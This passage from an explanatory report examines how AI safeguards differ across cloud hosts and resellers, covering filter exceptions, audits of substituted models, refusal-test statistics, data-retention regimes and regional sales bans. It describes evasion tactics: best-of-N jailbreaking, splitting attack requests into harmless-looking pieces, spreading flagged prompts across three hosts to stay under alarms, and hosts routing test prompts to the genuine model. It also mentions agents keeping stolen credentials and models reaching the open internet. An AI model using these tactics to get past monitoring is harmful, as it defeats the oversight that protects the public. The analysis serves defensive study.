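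Anthropic had put the rate at under 5% of sessions, but that figure covered all uses, and these questions were full of medical terms that also occur in dangerous biology. The researchers tested only Anthropic's own web interface, on a version that Anthropic has since replaced. Even so, a host that offered the launch version without the classifier would have sold a noticeably different product. To match Anthropic's service, it would have needed the same classifier at the same sensitivity, with Opus 4.8 running alongside. Adiniaev and colleagues report that Anthropic later said it had deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. A host that handles the resulting complaints would have good reason to ask for a narrower setting.

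Classifiers also make it hard to find out what the weights would do alone. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 19 models 15 prompts about harmful biology, five times each. Any well-behaved model should refuse these prompts, and the four Claude models always did, but all 300 of their refusals came back as filtered content, not as text that the model had written. The researchers therefore attribute Claude's refusals to the whole access path, meaning everything between the user's prompt and the answer. The perfect score is weak evidence of how the same models would respond on a route without a filter.

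### Microsoft's configurable guardrails

Microsoft's filters for the models it sells on Azure, including OpenAI's, are called guardrails. They sort content by type, such as violence, and by severity. Every customer can change the severity level at which a filter starts to block. But customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the guardrails partly or fully off, or to modify abuse monitoring, a separate safeguard that looks for misuse by account holders.

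Microsoft considers these applications only from customers and partners that are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme, and they must also meet other requirements. The criteria for turning off abuse monitoring may be stricter for some advanced models.

Microsoft's rules would therefore allow three companies to use the same OpenAI model on Azure, one with the default filter, one with a looser filter and one with no filter. The company with the looser filter would not have had to explain its choice to anyone. This arrangement does not cover Claude in Microsoft's Foundry catalogue, because Anthropic sells and runs it.

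*IRONIC* (2025), a study of sarcasm in captioned images, offers weak evidence that Azure was stricter than OpenAI's own service. The researchers used GPT-4o on Azure with a filter set to block only high-severity content, but the filter or the model still rejected more than 50 images. When they sent those images to OpenAI's service, they got answers. The evidence is weak because they reran only the rejected images, so they would have missed any that OpenAI blocked and Azure let through. They may also have used a different version of GPT-4o for the rerun.

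### The case for exceptions, and the risk

Filters often block people whose work involves unpleasant material. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 on Azure to summarise patients' stays at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust, a group of five London hospitals. The default filter classified language in some clinical notes as violent and blocked the prompts, so the team set up a custom configuration. In an earlier study, *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, Azure's filter blocked 3 of 200 emergency department notes, which the researchers had to leave out of GPT-4's results. Even at that rate, a hospital could not run a service that fails on patients with stab wounds.

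Police and online moderators have the same difficulty. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* mentions analysts who review threats and platforms that examine users' reports, and acknowledges that safety mechanisms cannot tell malicious intent from legitimate need. Security work may be the hardest case, because the invented bank in Seoul would ask for the same attack code as a thief.

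On Bedrock, some of the model makers' restrictions are absolute, but customers can ask the maker for an exception to others, so the maker at least learns that the customer exists. On Azure, customers apply to Microsoft for exceptions instead. AWS also advises customers to check that a model's policy permits their use, and then to measure how often each candidate model refuses requests involving their own material. This is sensible advice for a hospital, but it also gives model makers a commercial reason to make their models refuse less.

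The main risk is that an exception will cover more than the work that justified it. The London trust applied its configuration to its model endpoints, the addresses at which a host serves a model, so the configuration presumably covers whatever staff send there. That matters little in a closed hospital research environment. But if an integrator obtained an exception for the bank's security team and then ran other clients through the same endpoint, the exception would also cover those clients, even though Microsoft had never considered it for them. Microsoft also learns more from a managed account about who the customer is than about what its staff will type.

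A safer exception would switch off one filter on one endpoint for named users and expire unless someone renewed it. The model's trained refusals would still apply, which is a good reason for a lab not to rely on filters alone.

### The customer's instructions and fine-tuning

Developers usually put standing instructions, called a system message, before whatever the user types. A reseller that wraps a model in its own software can do this too, and its clients may never see the wording. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system messages on 36 of their prompts about protein design. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models tested, and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. For some models, a reseller's choice of wording can therefore matter more than the lab's policy.

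Instructions can also get lost between the customer and the model. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which sell access to several labs' models through one account. In 25-turn conversations, the researchers gave the model an identity and a user's preference early on, then asked for both at the end. Models recalled these details less well on some gateways. The researchers also found that gateways had swapped models without notice. A gateway that silently drops the beginning of a long conversation could drop the customer's safety instructions with it.

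Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the lab's refusal tests on the original model don't cover the version the customer is using. The lab can decline to offer fine-tuning through a given distribution channel, or test each fine-tuned version before the host serves it.

### Testing whether two routes serve the same model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a standard statistical method, the two-sample test, to check whether a host is running the same model as a trusted copy. The auditor collects many answers from each and tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. Many answers are needed because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, so one differing answer doesn't show that the models differ.

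The test needs a measure of similarity between two answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues simply counted the positions at which the two texts had the same character or word fragment. They then calculated a distance:

distance = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the host's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose two trusted answers match at 12 positions on average, as do two of the host's answers, but a trusted answer and a host's answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could arise by chance, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates the distance, repeating this many times. If the random sets almost never produce a distance that large, the auditor concludes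 that the host is serving something different.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a real change about three times in four. The changes included quantized weights and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text). The test was much weaker at detecting a mild loss of precision that is common in the industry. It usually detected fine-tuning, even after one pass through 1,000 examples and even when the prompts were unrelated to the new training.

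Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that were serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged 11, for less than a dollar per audit. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and several of Amazon Bedrock's failed. All the endpoints at Azure and at Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that would affect the model's answers. An established cloud provider can evidently serve a model that differs measurably from the original, though the test does not show why it differs or whether the difference affects safety.

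Testing has since become even cheaper. *Forty Questions* (2026) put 96 questions, four times each, to 104 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. The audit cost $7.20. Besides trying to identify each model, it compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model. That comparison doesn't require a trusted copy of the model, but it would miss a change that most of the hosts had made.

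These audits mostly cover open models, which auditors can run themselves. An outsider auditing a closed model such as Claude has to use the lab's own service as the reference, and that service includes the lab's filters. The lab has the weights and could use the model itself as the reference, so it is best placed to audit the companies that host its model.

### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi K2 models, publicly tests other companies that host them. It found that their versions often performed worse than its own. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* focuses on tool calls, in which a model has other software do something, such as run a search. Moonshot sends each host 4,000 requests and checks whether the model calls a tool when Moonshot's own service would, and whether the call follows the required format.

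In November 2025, every tool call from Moonshot's own service for Kimi K2 Thinking had a valid format, compared with about 86% on Google Vertex and 85% on Together. For decisions about when to call a tool, Moonshot required an agreement score of at least 73%, close to the 76% its own service averaged when the company tested it against itself. A lab that tests refusals also needs to measure this ordinary variation, or it will accuse hosts of changes they have not made.

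Some of the failures were accidental. An engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, traced problems to outdated chat templates, which arrange a conversation in the form the model expects. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using a newer copy of the model's files. A safeguard could fail in the same way without anyone deciding to weaken it.

*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader tool that Moonshot AI has since released. It checks settings, image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding, and a full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do, and it plans a public leaderboard. None of the checks covers refusals. A lab with a handful of authorised hosts could add a set of harmful prompts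 and require hosts to pass before launching each model. Moonshot has less leverage because anyone can download its weights and serve them.

### The shadow API study

The worst results come from relay services, unauthorised resellers that forward other people's requests through their own accounts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. It identified 17 of them in use in 187 academic papers and tested three closely, with eight models on each. The tests used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to selected questions with those of known models, and 11 of the 24 endpoints failed. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

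*KBF* (2026) reports a similar audit of eleven relay platforms, which flagged 12 of 42 endpoints. Ten of the 12 were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. These were the two most expensive models in the audit, so sellers would save the most by swapping them.

A model's fingerprint can match even when its behaviour differs. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched on all three services that Zhang and colleagues tested, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% on Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the services reduced how much the model could reason before answering, but they could not confirm this.

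The team disguised harmful requests in four ways and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. Scores on the relays were sometimes lower and sometimes higher than on the official services. With one disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 on Google's service and about 0.67 on the relays. With another, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 on OpenAI's service and 0.04 on one relay, a difference too small to mean much. The lower Gemini scores don't necessarily mean the relays were safer, since a model with less room to reason may be worse at giving harmful help.

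Zhang and colleagues also tested their methods on endpoints they had set up themselves, so they knew the right answers. Fingerprinting missed 5% of the swaps and Model Equality Testing missed 18.67%, so a pass is only moderate evidence that a route is genuine. The failure rates for relay services should not be applied to authorised resellers, which risk losing their contracts, but the same methods work on both.

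### How many prompts a refusal test needs

Good comparisons of one model's refusals across authorised hosts are scarce, although the basic method is simple. An auditor sends the same harmful prompts to the model through two hosts, with the same system message and settings, and counts the refusals from each. Weidener and colleagues used Anthropic's service, Bedrock and OpenRouter, but did not compare the same model on any two of them.

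Suppose the model refuses 99% of these prompts on the lab's own service, and the lab wants to know if a host's rate has fallen to 97%. The fall looks small, but it triples the number of harmful prompts that get an answer, from one in a hundred to three. The lab accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the routes are in fact the same. It also wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of prompts per route:

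n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.03) ÷ (0.99 − 0.97)² ≈ 765

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. The middle bracket measures how much the two results would vary by chance, and the last bracket is the square of the difference to be detected. With 765 prompts, the lab would expect about 8 answers on its own service and 23 on the host's.

Smaller drops in the refusal rate take many more prompts to detect. Fewer than 100 prompts per route would be enough to detect a drop from 99% to 90%, but a drop to 98% would take about 2,300. In *RefusalBench*, GPT-5.5 refused all 75 attempts at the harmful prompts, but the researchers' margin of error still allowed for a true rate as low as 95.1%, so a test of that size could not distinguish 99% from 97%.

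The formula also assumes that each result is independent. Asking 153 prompts five times each produces 765 answers, but less information than 765 different prompts would, because a prompt that gets through once is likely to get through again. Some repetition is still useful, because models treat some prompts inconsistently and a single answer to such a prompt is weak evidence about the route. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four fairly small models and found that between 6.7% and 12.0% of harmful prompts got noticeably inconsistent treatment when researchers changed only the random elements of the model's settings.

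Both routes receive the same prompts, so the auditor can focus on those where the results differ. About 390 prompts would be enough in the best case, where the host's version answers everything the lab's version answers and a little more. A lab that tests twenty faultless routes at the 5% significance level can expect about one false alarm, so it should repeat any failed test with new prompts before confronting the host.

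### What a refusal test misses

A host could pass a test made up only of harmful prompts by refusing nearly everything. In *RefusalBench*, Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of requests involving dangerous organisms and toxins, but also 91.5% of matching requests about ordinary human proteins. A fair test therefore also needs harmless prompts, preferably ones that resemble the harmful ones.

Counting refusals also misses partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused or deflected only 17.0% of the riskier requests, but it gave incomplete or hedged answers to another 64.3%. Two routes could have the same refusal rate even if one gave much more help in its hedged answers. Somebody has to read or score the answers, which takes more work than counting refusals. Testing with plain English prompts would also miss weaknesses that appear only when a user disguises the request or writes in another language.

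A single test may miss an intermittent change. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) separates intermittent changes from persistent ones and from adaptive routing, in which the host decides request by request what to serve. A dishonest host that recognised the test prompts could send them to the genuine model. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing a few test questions into normal traffic every day or every few thousand requests. Keeping the prompts secret also helps, and Weidener and colleagues did this with their 15 most harmful ones.

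A test account may not show what a customer's users can do. An auditor who opens a new Azure account gets the default guardrails, but the customer the lab is worried about may have Microsoft's permission to run without them. To find out, the lab would have to test from inside the customer's deployment or get the settings from Microsoft. Even then, testing prompts one at a time could miss an attacker who splits a request for attack code into forty innocent-looking questions over several days, because each question might get an answer on every route. Only a company that can see the whole account over time has a chance of noticing the pattern.

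## Who sees the traffic on a reseller's platform

Splitting a request for attack code into forty innocent-looking questions works only if nobody reviews the questions together. Whether anyone can review them depends on who stores the prompts, for how long, and who may read them. On Amazon Bedrock, these arrangements changed three times between June and November 2026, as Anthropic, the cloud platforms and their customers argued over them.

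### Misuse that shows only across many requests

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as an example of an attack that can be detected only by looking at multiple requests together. One refused prompt is weak evidence of an attack because honest users often trigger refusals, but three hundred near-copies from one account in an hour are strong evidence.

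An attack is harder to spot when every piece is harmless on its own. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and then, in a later one, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Security engineers ask all these questions at work, so a classifier that scores one conversation at a time has almost no evidence of an attack.

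AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, spread the evidence even further. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic documented in September. One agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Thieves can also steal credentials from the lab's own customers. Someone using a bank's stolen access key may ask for nothing forbidden, and the main clue is a sudden change in how the account is used.

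A host could try to detect these attacks without storing any text by keeping only a running score for each account. Anthropic has done something like this for customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which a company does not store prompts and outputs after answering a request. Anthropic discarded the text, with exceptions for legal duties and misuse, but kept the results of its safety classifiers. A running score would catch best-of-N jailbreaking but miss the attack in harmless pieces, because each piece scores close to zero and the total stays low.

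Investigators also cannot review text that nobody kept. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had reached the open internet. Anthropic picked out 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and in August found an incident from January. If the company had deleted those transcripts after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone by early March. Keeping transcripts for 30 days is enough to connect conversations a week apart, but not enough when investigators learn what to look for months later.

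### One abuser on three hosts

Storing prompts helps only the company that stores them. Suppose three cloud platforms host the same model, and each counts the prompts its classifier flags on each account. An honest security tester triggers about 20 flags a month, and each host investigates any account that reaches 40. If honest testers' counts vary only by chance (following a Poisson distribution), about one in 19,000 will reach 40 in a given month. A host with 10,000 such customers would wrongly investigate about one every two months, which is manageable.

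Now suppose an attacker opens an account with each host and divides the work between them.

| Host | Flagged prompts in 30 days | Alarm level | Honest testers who would reach this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 40 | 1 in 370 |
| B | 31 | 40 | 1 in 74 |
| C | 28 | 40 | 1 in 19 |
| All three together | 93 | None, because nobody adds them up | 1 in 21,000 |

The last row compares the attacker with an honest tester who also has an account on all three hosts and averages 60 flags in total. Among such testers, a total of 93 is about as rare as a count of 40 on a single host. The attacker's total would therefore justify an investigation by the standard the hosts use for their own alarms, but each host sees only its own count, which looks like that of a fairly busy tester.

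The hosts can't fix this by lowering their thresholds. If host C investigated every account with at least 28 flags, it would catch the attacker but also investigate about 525 of its 10,000 honest testers every month. Real customers also differ much more than the Poisson assumption allows, so hosts would probably set their alarms above 40, and the attacker could collect even more flags without being investigated.

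The counts can be added together only if someone knows that the three accounts belong to one person, who may have used three company names and three payment cards. Similar wording in the prompts may be the best remaining clue, but finding it requires comparing text from all three hosts. The lab is the natural choice to do this because it is the only company that deals with all three, but when a cloud provider runs the service, the lab does not see the prompts.

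### June 2026: thirty days on every platform

Before June, Bedrock customers could use every Claude model offered there without AWS storing their prompts or showing them to Anthropic. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards and restricted access, and designated both as Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and "create elevated risk if misused".

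Models designated Mythos-class came under a new rule that each prompt and output had to be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* applied the rule "on every platform where these models are offered". Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, including those that used Claude through Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

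Bedrock implements such rules through retention modes, which a customer sets for a whole account in one AWS region or for a single project. AWS ranks the modes from least to most permissive.

| Mode | What the customer allows |
|---|---|
| none | AWS stores nothing |
| default | AWS may store text if the model's own terms call for it |
| aws_review | AWS stores text, and its staff may read it |
| provider_data_share | AWS stores text and may share it with the model's maker |

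Each model has a minimum mode, and Bedrock blocks requests from customers who have set a lower one. According to AWS, Fable 5 required provider_data_share at launch, the most permissive of the four modes. Customers had to turn it on with a typed command because the Bedrock website had no button for it. In another launch announcement, AWS (2026) still described Bedrock as the service that keeps customers' data within AWS infrastructure.

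Anthropic may never have received any of this text. According to its page on Covered Models, data retained for Bedrock customers stays in AWS, and AWS now describes provider_data_share as a legacy setting that grants a permission nobody uses. AWS also says it does not share content with model makers "today", which does not rule out sharing in June. Whether AWS actually shared the text would have mattered little to a bank's lawyers, because they have to judge what a contract permits.

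### Customers object, and AWS becomes the reviewer

Regulated companies were the main objectors. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the new models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This overstates the GDPR's restrictions, since a supplier may store personal data for a limited time if it has a legal basis and a suitable contract, and security can be a legitimate purpose.

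The practical obstacles were more convincing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that customers told Anthropic they would have to notify all their own clients and change contracts for each additional company that held their data. Many also work under rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and those rules could bar even a trustworthy reviewer at Anthropic or AWS.

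Anthropic also faced pressure from competition. On August 19 Axios reported that OpenAI had previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect risks over time without giving OpenAI access to sensitive customer data. Anthropic defended its own rule as necessary for security. According to Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026), Reuters reported a day after the Axios story that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic says it designed the new system with more than 100 customers, so it had probably started work before OpenAI's preview.

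Fable 5.1 arrived at the start of September with a different arrangement on Bedrock. Customers had to set aws_review, and AWS announced that the model did not require sharing data with its maker. AWS keeps all the traffic, and its staff may read flagged prompts. The same terms now apply to Fable 5, which had returned to Bedrock after going offline in June.

This arrangement met the objection to Anthropic seeing the data, and AWS customers already trusted AWS with plenty of other data. It did not help companies whose rules forbid any outsider to read their files. It also means that Anthropic sets the retention rule while another company applies it, and Anthropic cannot read the text to check the reviewers' judgement.

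Switching on aws_review for Fable also does not affect older models. Claude Opus 4.8 permits the mode none, so AWS still does not store its traffic. An attacker who needed only Opus 4.8 would leave no stored text on Bedrock. Anthropic is in effect assuming that most of the danger comes from the Covered Models' extra capability, which is plausible for sophisticated cyberattacks but less so for fraud.

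For the hypothetical bank in Seoul, where prompts are stored could matter more than who reviews them. Bedrock can send requests to another region when servers are busy, a feature called cross-region inference, and AWS then stores the prompts in the region that processed them. If the integrator left this feature on, the bank's questions about its payment software could end up outside Korea.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

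On September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, or EFS, under which the customer holds the stored text and receives the alerts. It works in roughly five steps:

1. The model answers a request, with the real-time classifiers running as usual.
2. The prompt and output go to storage in the customer's own cloud account, and the customer can encrypt them with its own keys. Once the transfer is complete, neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy.
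3. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for signs of stolen credentials, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended.
4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer can feed it into its existing security software.
5. The customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, as Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, describes.

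According to Pogorelec, the cloud provider runs the automated systems on Bedrock and Google Cloud, and the data never leaves the provider's environment. Anthropic runs them on its own platform and on Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer pays for the storage.

Anthropic markets the result as zero data retention, which stretches the term because a copy of every prompt still exists for 30 days. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes the scheme as a requirement for companies to keep the text on their own servers. Popular AI had made the same objection in August, arguing that moving a mandatory copy does not eliminate it. A court could order the customer to hand over the copy, and a hacker could steal it. But companies already protect many similar records,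 and most would rather protect one more than explain to clients why a supplier has it.

EFS has been in public beta for eligible customers since November 23. At the end of November it was available on Anthropic's platform, both AWS services and Google Cloud, but not yet on Microsoft Foundry.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 as another Covered Model, and three sets of terms now apply to it:

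- **By default**, a host or Anthropic stores all traffic for 30 days. On Bedrock, the customer has to set aws_review, as for Fable 5.1.
- **Under EFS**, an eligible customer stores the text and investigates the alerts.
- **During the transition to EFS**, eligible customers may use Fable 5.2 with true zero data retention, but only for their own internal applications.

The transitional terms are the loosest because the text isn't stored and can't be searched for patterns. Anthropic calls the terms temporary but gives no end date. For Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS will end them on December 31, 2026, and will then store all traffic again unless the customer has moved to EFS. Until then, some of the largest users of Anthropic's most capable public model are subject only to request-by-request checks, which Anthropic called insufficient in June. These users are mostly known, regulated companies, so the risk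 is probably modest, though credential thieves prefer accounts like theirs.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

AWS treats OpenAI's models on Bedrock differently from Claude. For all of them except the open-weight gpt-oss family, it stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and runs further automated checks on it. Customers may also request zero data retention. Storing only flagged traffic protects privacy much better, since AWS immediately deletes the great majority of harmless prompts. The classifier would catch best-of-N jailbreaking but could easily miss Houze's example, in which no single question looks bad enough to flag. OpenAI's own explanation of why context matters is therefore an argument against this arrangement.

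Private Safety Processing is OpenAI's attempt to keep that context for its own customers. The Stack describes it as similar to EFS, and both rely on automated checks over a longer history. If both labs make such systems standard, customers will have less reason to choose a lab for its weaker monitoring, so imitation between competitors improves safety here.

According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI's models on Azure, the company may by default store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and authorised employees may read flagged ones. Approved customers can get modified abuse monitoring, under which Microsoft stores no prompts for this purpose and no employee reads them. This exemption removes the human reviewer and much of the evidence. EFS also removes the outside reviewer, but it leaves a record that the customer's own staff can read.

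Anthropic operates Claude in Microsoft Foundry, so Anthropic's rule applies there. A company with zero data retention on Foundry has to open a separate Azure subscription for Covered Models. On Google Cloud, customers must turn on retention, and Google keeps the stored text, according to Anthropic's page on retention practices. That page leaves the details of review to Google's documentation. Google runs the EFS checks on its platform, so it probably runs the default checks too.

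*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* lists three questions that anyone sending private data to an AI service should ask: where the company stores the data, for how long, and what it does with it. A lab also needs to know who finds out about a violation and who can then act on it.

| Arrangement | Who stores prompts | Who reviews | Who learns of a violation first | Who can act |
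|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered Models on Anthropic's platform or Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, all traffic | Anthropic's software, then a few approved staff | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Covered Models on Bedrock | AWS, all traffic | AWS's software, then AWS staff | AWS | AWS; Anthropic if it hears of the case |
| Covered Models on Google Cloud | Google, all traffic | Probably Google | Probably Google | Google; Anthropic if it hears of the case |
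| EFS | The customer, all traffic | Anthropic's or the cloud's software, then the customer's staff | The customer | The customer; Anthropic or the cloud if the customer reports it |
| Transitional zero data retention | Nobody | Real-time classifiers only | Whoever runs the classifiers | The host |
| OpenAI's models on Bedrock | AWS, flagged traffic only | AWS's software | AWS | AWS |
| OpenAI's models on Azure, default | Microsoft | Microsoft's software, then Microsoft staff | Microsoft | Microsoft |
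| OpenAI's models on Azure, modified monitoring | Nobody | No human reviewer | Microsoft, if its live systems notice | Microsoft |

Anthropic is the first to learn of a violation in only one of the six arrangements that involve stored text. OpenAI is first in none, although the host can pass on what it finds. Labs therefore depend mainly on reports from other companies to learn how their models are being misused.

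### Privacy and competition against detection

Companies have good reasons to dislike having their prompts stored, even if they trust the lab. A month of a bank's prompts may contain customer records, unannounced deals and descriptions of the bank's security holes. On its platform, Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers open flagged conversations, and records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. These controls reduce the risk from curious employees, but a large store of confidential text is still an attractive target to attackers.

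Some customers also compete with the company that would hold their data. Cognition and Factory sell AI coding agents, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. Both endorsed EFS in Anthropic's announcement because it prevents a supplier from holding code and customer data. Anthropic says it has never trained models on business customers' data without explicit permission. A competitor might believe that and still not want its customers' source code on Anthropic's servers.

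The safety case for storing data rests on a sound argument and a few striking incidents, but it lacks a measurement. Anthropic's announcement of EFS mentions "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse but gives no figure for how many attacks a real-time classifier would have missed but stored data revealed. Without that figure, a customer can't judge whether keeping data for 30 days helps catch one serious attack a week or one a year.

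An embarrassing failure at Anthropic is some of the best evidence for keeping records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged ones on the platforms where outside workers rate and talk to the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they had been vetted by outside vendors, not Anthropic. Anthropic could look for dangerous conversations afterwards only because the raw transcripts still existed. Under zero data retention, it could have fixed the setting but not found out what people had done while the blocking was off.

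Thirty days of storage is therefore reasonable for the most capable models, provided that the text can stay with a company the customer already trusts. EFS comes close to meeting that condition for a large bank, which has a security department and wants to know if a thief is using its account. It is less convincing for smaller companies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A company with two overworked security engineers may let Safety Cases pile up, and even well-staffed teams will judge the same alert differently.

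The scheme fails if the customer is the abuser, because the customer receives the alerts about its own misuse. To guard against this, Anthropic admits only eligible organisations, keeps the real-time classifiers running, and reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention after misuse. A customer that controls the storage and the keys could presumably also block the monitoring. If it does, the lab or host should treat that as a reason to suspend access.

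### Alerts that stop at the reseller

EFS needs more care when the customer is a reseller. If the integrator in Seoul qualified for it, the bank's prompts would go into the integrator's storage, and Safety Cases about the bank would go to the integrator's security team. The reviewer would work for the integrator, a local IT firm that may also serve the bank's competitors, instead of for AWS. AWS's staff could no longer read the flagged text, and the integrator would decide whether to report its own paying client.

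Anthropic seems to have recognized part of this problem. The transitional terms cover a customer's internal applications, and a company that builds a product on Claude must agree terms with Anthropic before offering zero data retention to its own eligible customers. Anthropic is also working to extend EFS to such products. For resellers, it should insist that the final client holds its own text and that the host receives a copy of every Safety Case. The copy would reveal little, since these alerts contain no prompts, but the integrator could no longer ignore an alert unnoticed.

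None of these arrangements would catch the attacker with 34, 31 and 28 flags on three hosts. EFS may make that harder, because it divides the stored text among many customers as well as several clouds. The hosts could still help without sharing any prompts, by sending the lab monthly flag counts for their busier accounts, along with coded versions of the payment card and company registration number behind each one. They would have to include accounts below their own alarm levels, because all three of the attacker's accounts fall below them.

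If the attacker had paid with the same card everywhere, the lab would see three counts under one code and add them to get 93. With three cards and three borrowed company names, the counts would look like those of three unrelated customers, so the method is limited by how well each seller checks who is buying.

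## Regional bans and unauthorised resale

Labs that check buyers look mainly at the buyers' location and ownership. Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy lists the countries where people may use Claude, and Anthropic's terms forbid use anywhere else. China and Russia are not on the list. OpenAI also bans the use of its models in China. Such rules are fairly easy to apply to a person using a model in Shanghai, but much harder to apply to a company with its head office in Shanghai, a subsidiary in Singapore and an account with an American cloud provider.

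### Location, employer and owner

Until September 2025, a Chinese company could often buy access to Claude through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) then extended its ban on sales to those regions to cover organisations controlled from them through ownership, wherever the organisations operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Anthropic argued that the law in countries like China can force a company to share data or work with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad cannot easily refuse. It also worried about distillation, in which a developer uses a strong model's answers to train a cheaper one.

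According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), the current rules for Claude exclude people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered in one (along with their employees abroad), and companies in which people or organisations from one hold a controlling stake. An engineer posted to Seoul by a Moscow bank is therefore barred from using Claude there, but a Russian citizen who lives in Seoul and works for a Korean bank is allowed to, because the policy does not mention nationality.

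The lawyer Nicholas Cook told the news agency AFP that Anthropic was the first major US AI company to publicly impose such a ban, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Cook expected a modest immediate effect, partly because many of the affected companies had already turned to Chinese models. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

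The rule caused confusion again in November 2026, when Anthropic's updated Usage Policy took effect. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported that organisations under Russian control would lose access from November 12, including through cloud platforms. But Meduza compared the May and November versions of the Supported Regions page and found them identical. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) had described most of its changes as clarifications. A reseller that relied on the news could have concluded that it was allowed to serve these customers until November, although the ban was by then more than a year old.

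### Two ways to count indirect ownership

Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, and the holding company owns 70% of a software firm in Frankfurt. European investors own the rest of both. Whether the firm may use Claude depends on what "indirectly" means.

One method multiplies the shares along the chain. The Shanghai company then owns 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, or 42%, of the Frankfurt firm, and the firm may buy. The other method counts all the shares the Shanghai company controls. It has a majority of the holding company and can direct that company's votes, so the whole 70% counts as Shanghai's, and the firm may not buy.

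The two methods can also disagree the other way round. In the second example below, the Shanghai company owns only a minority stake in the holding company but also owns part of the Frankfurt firm directly.

| Ownership of the Frankfurt firm | Multiplying the shares | Following control |
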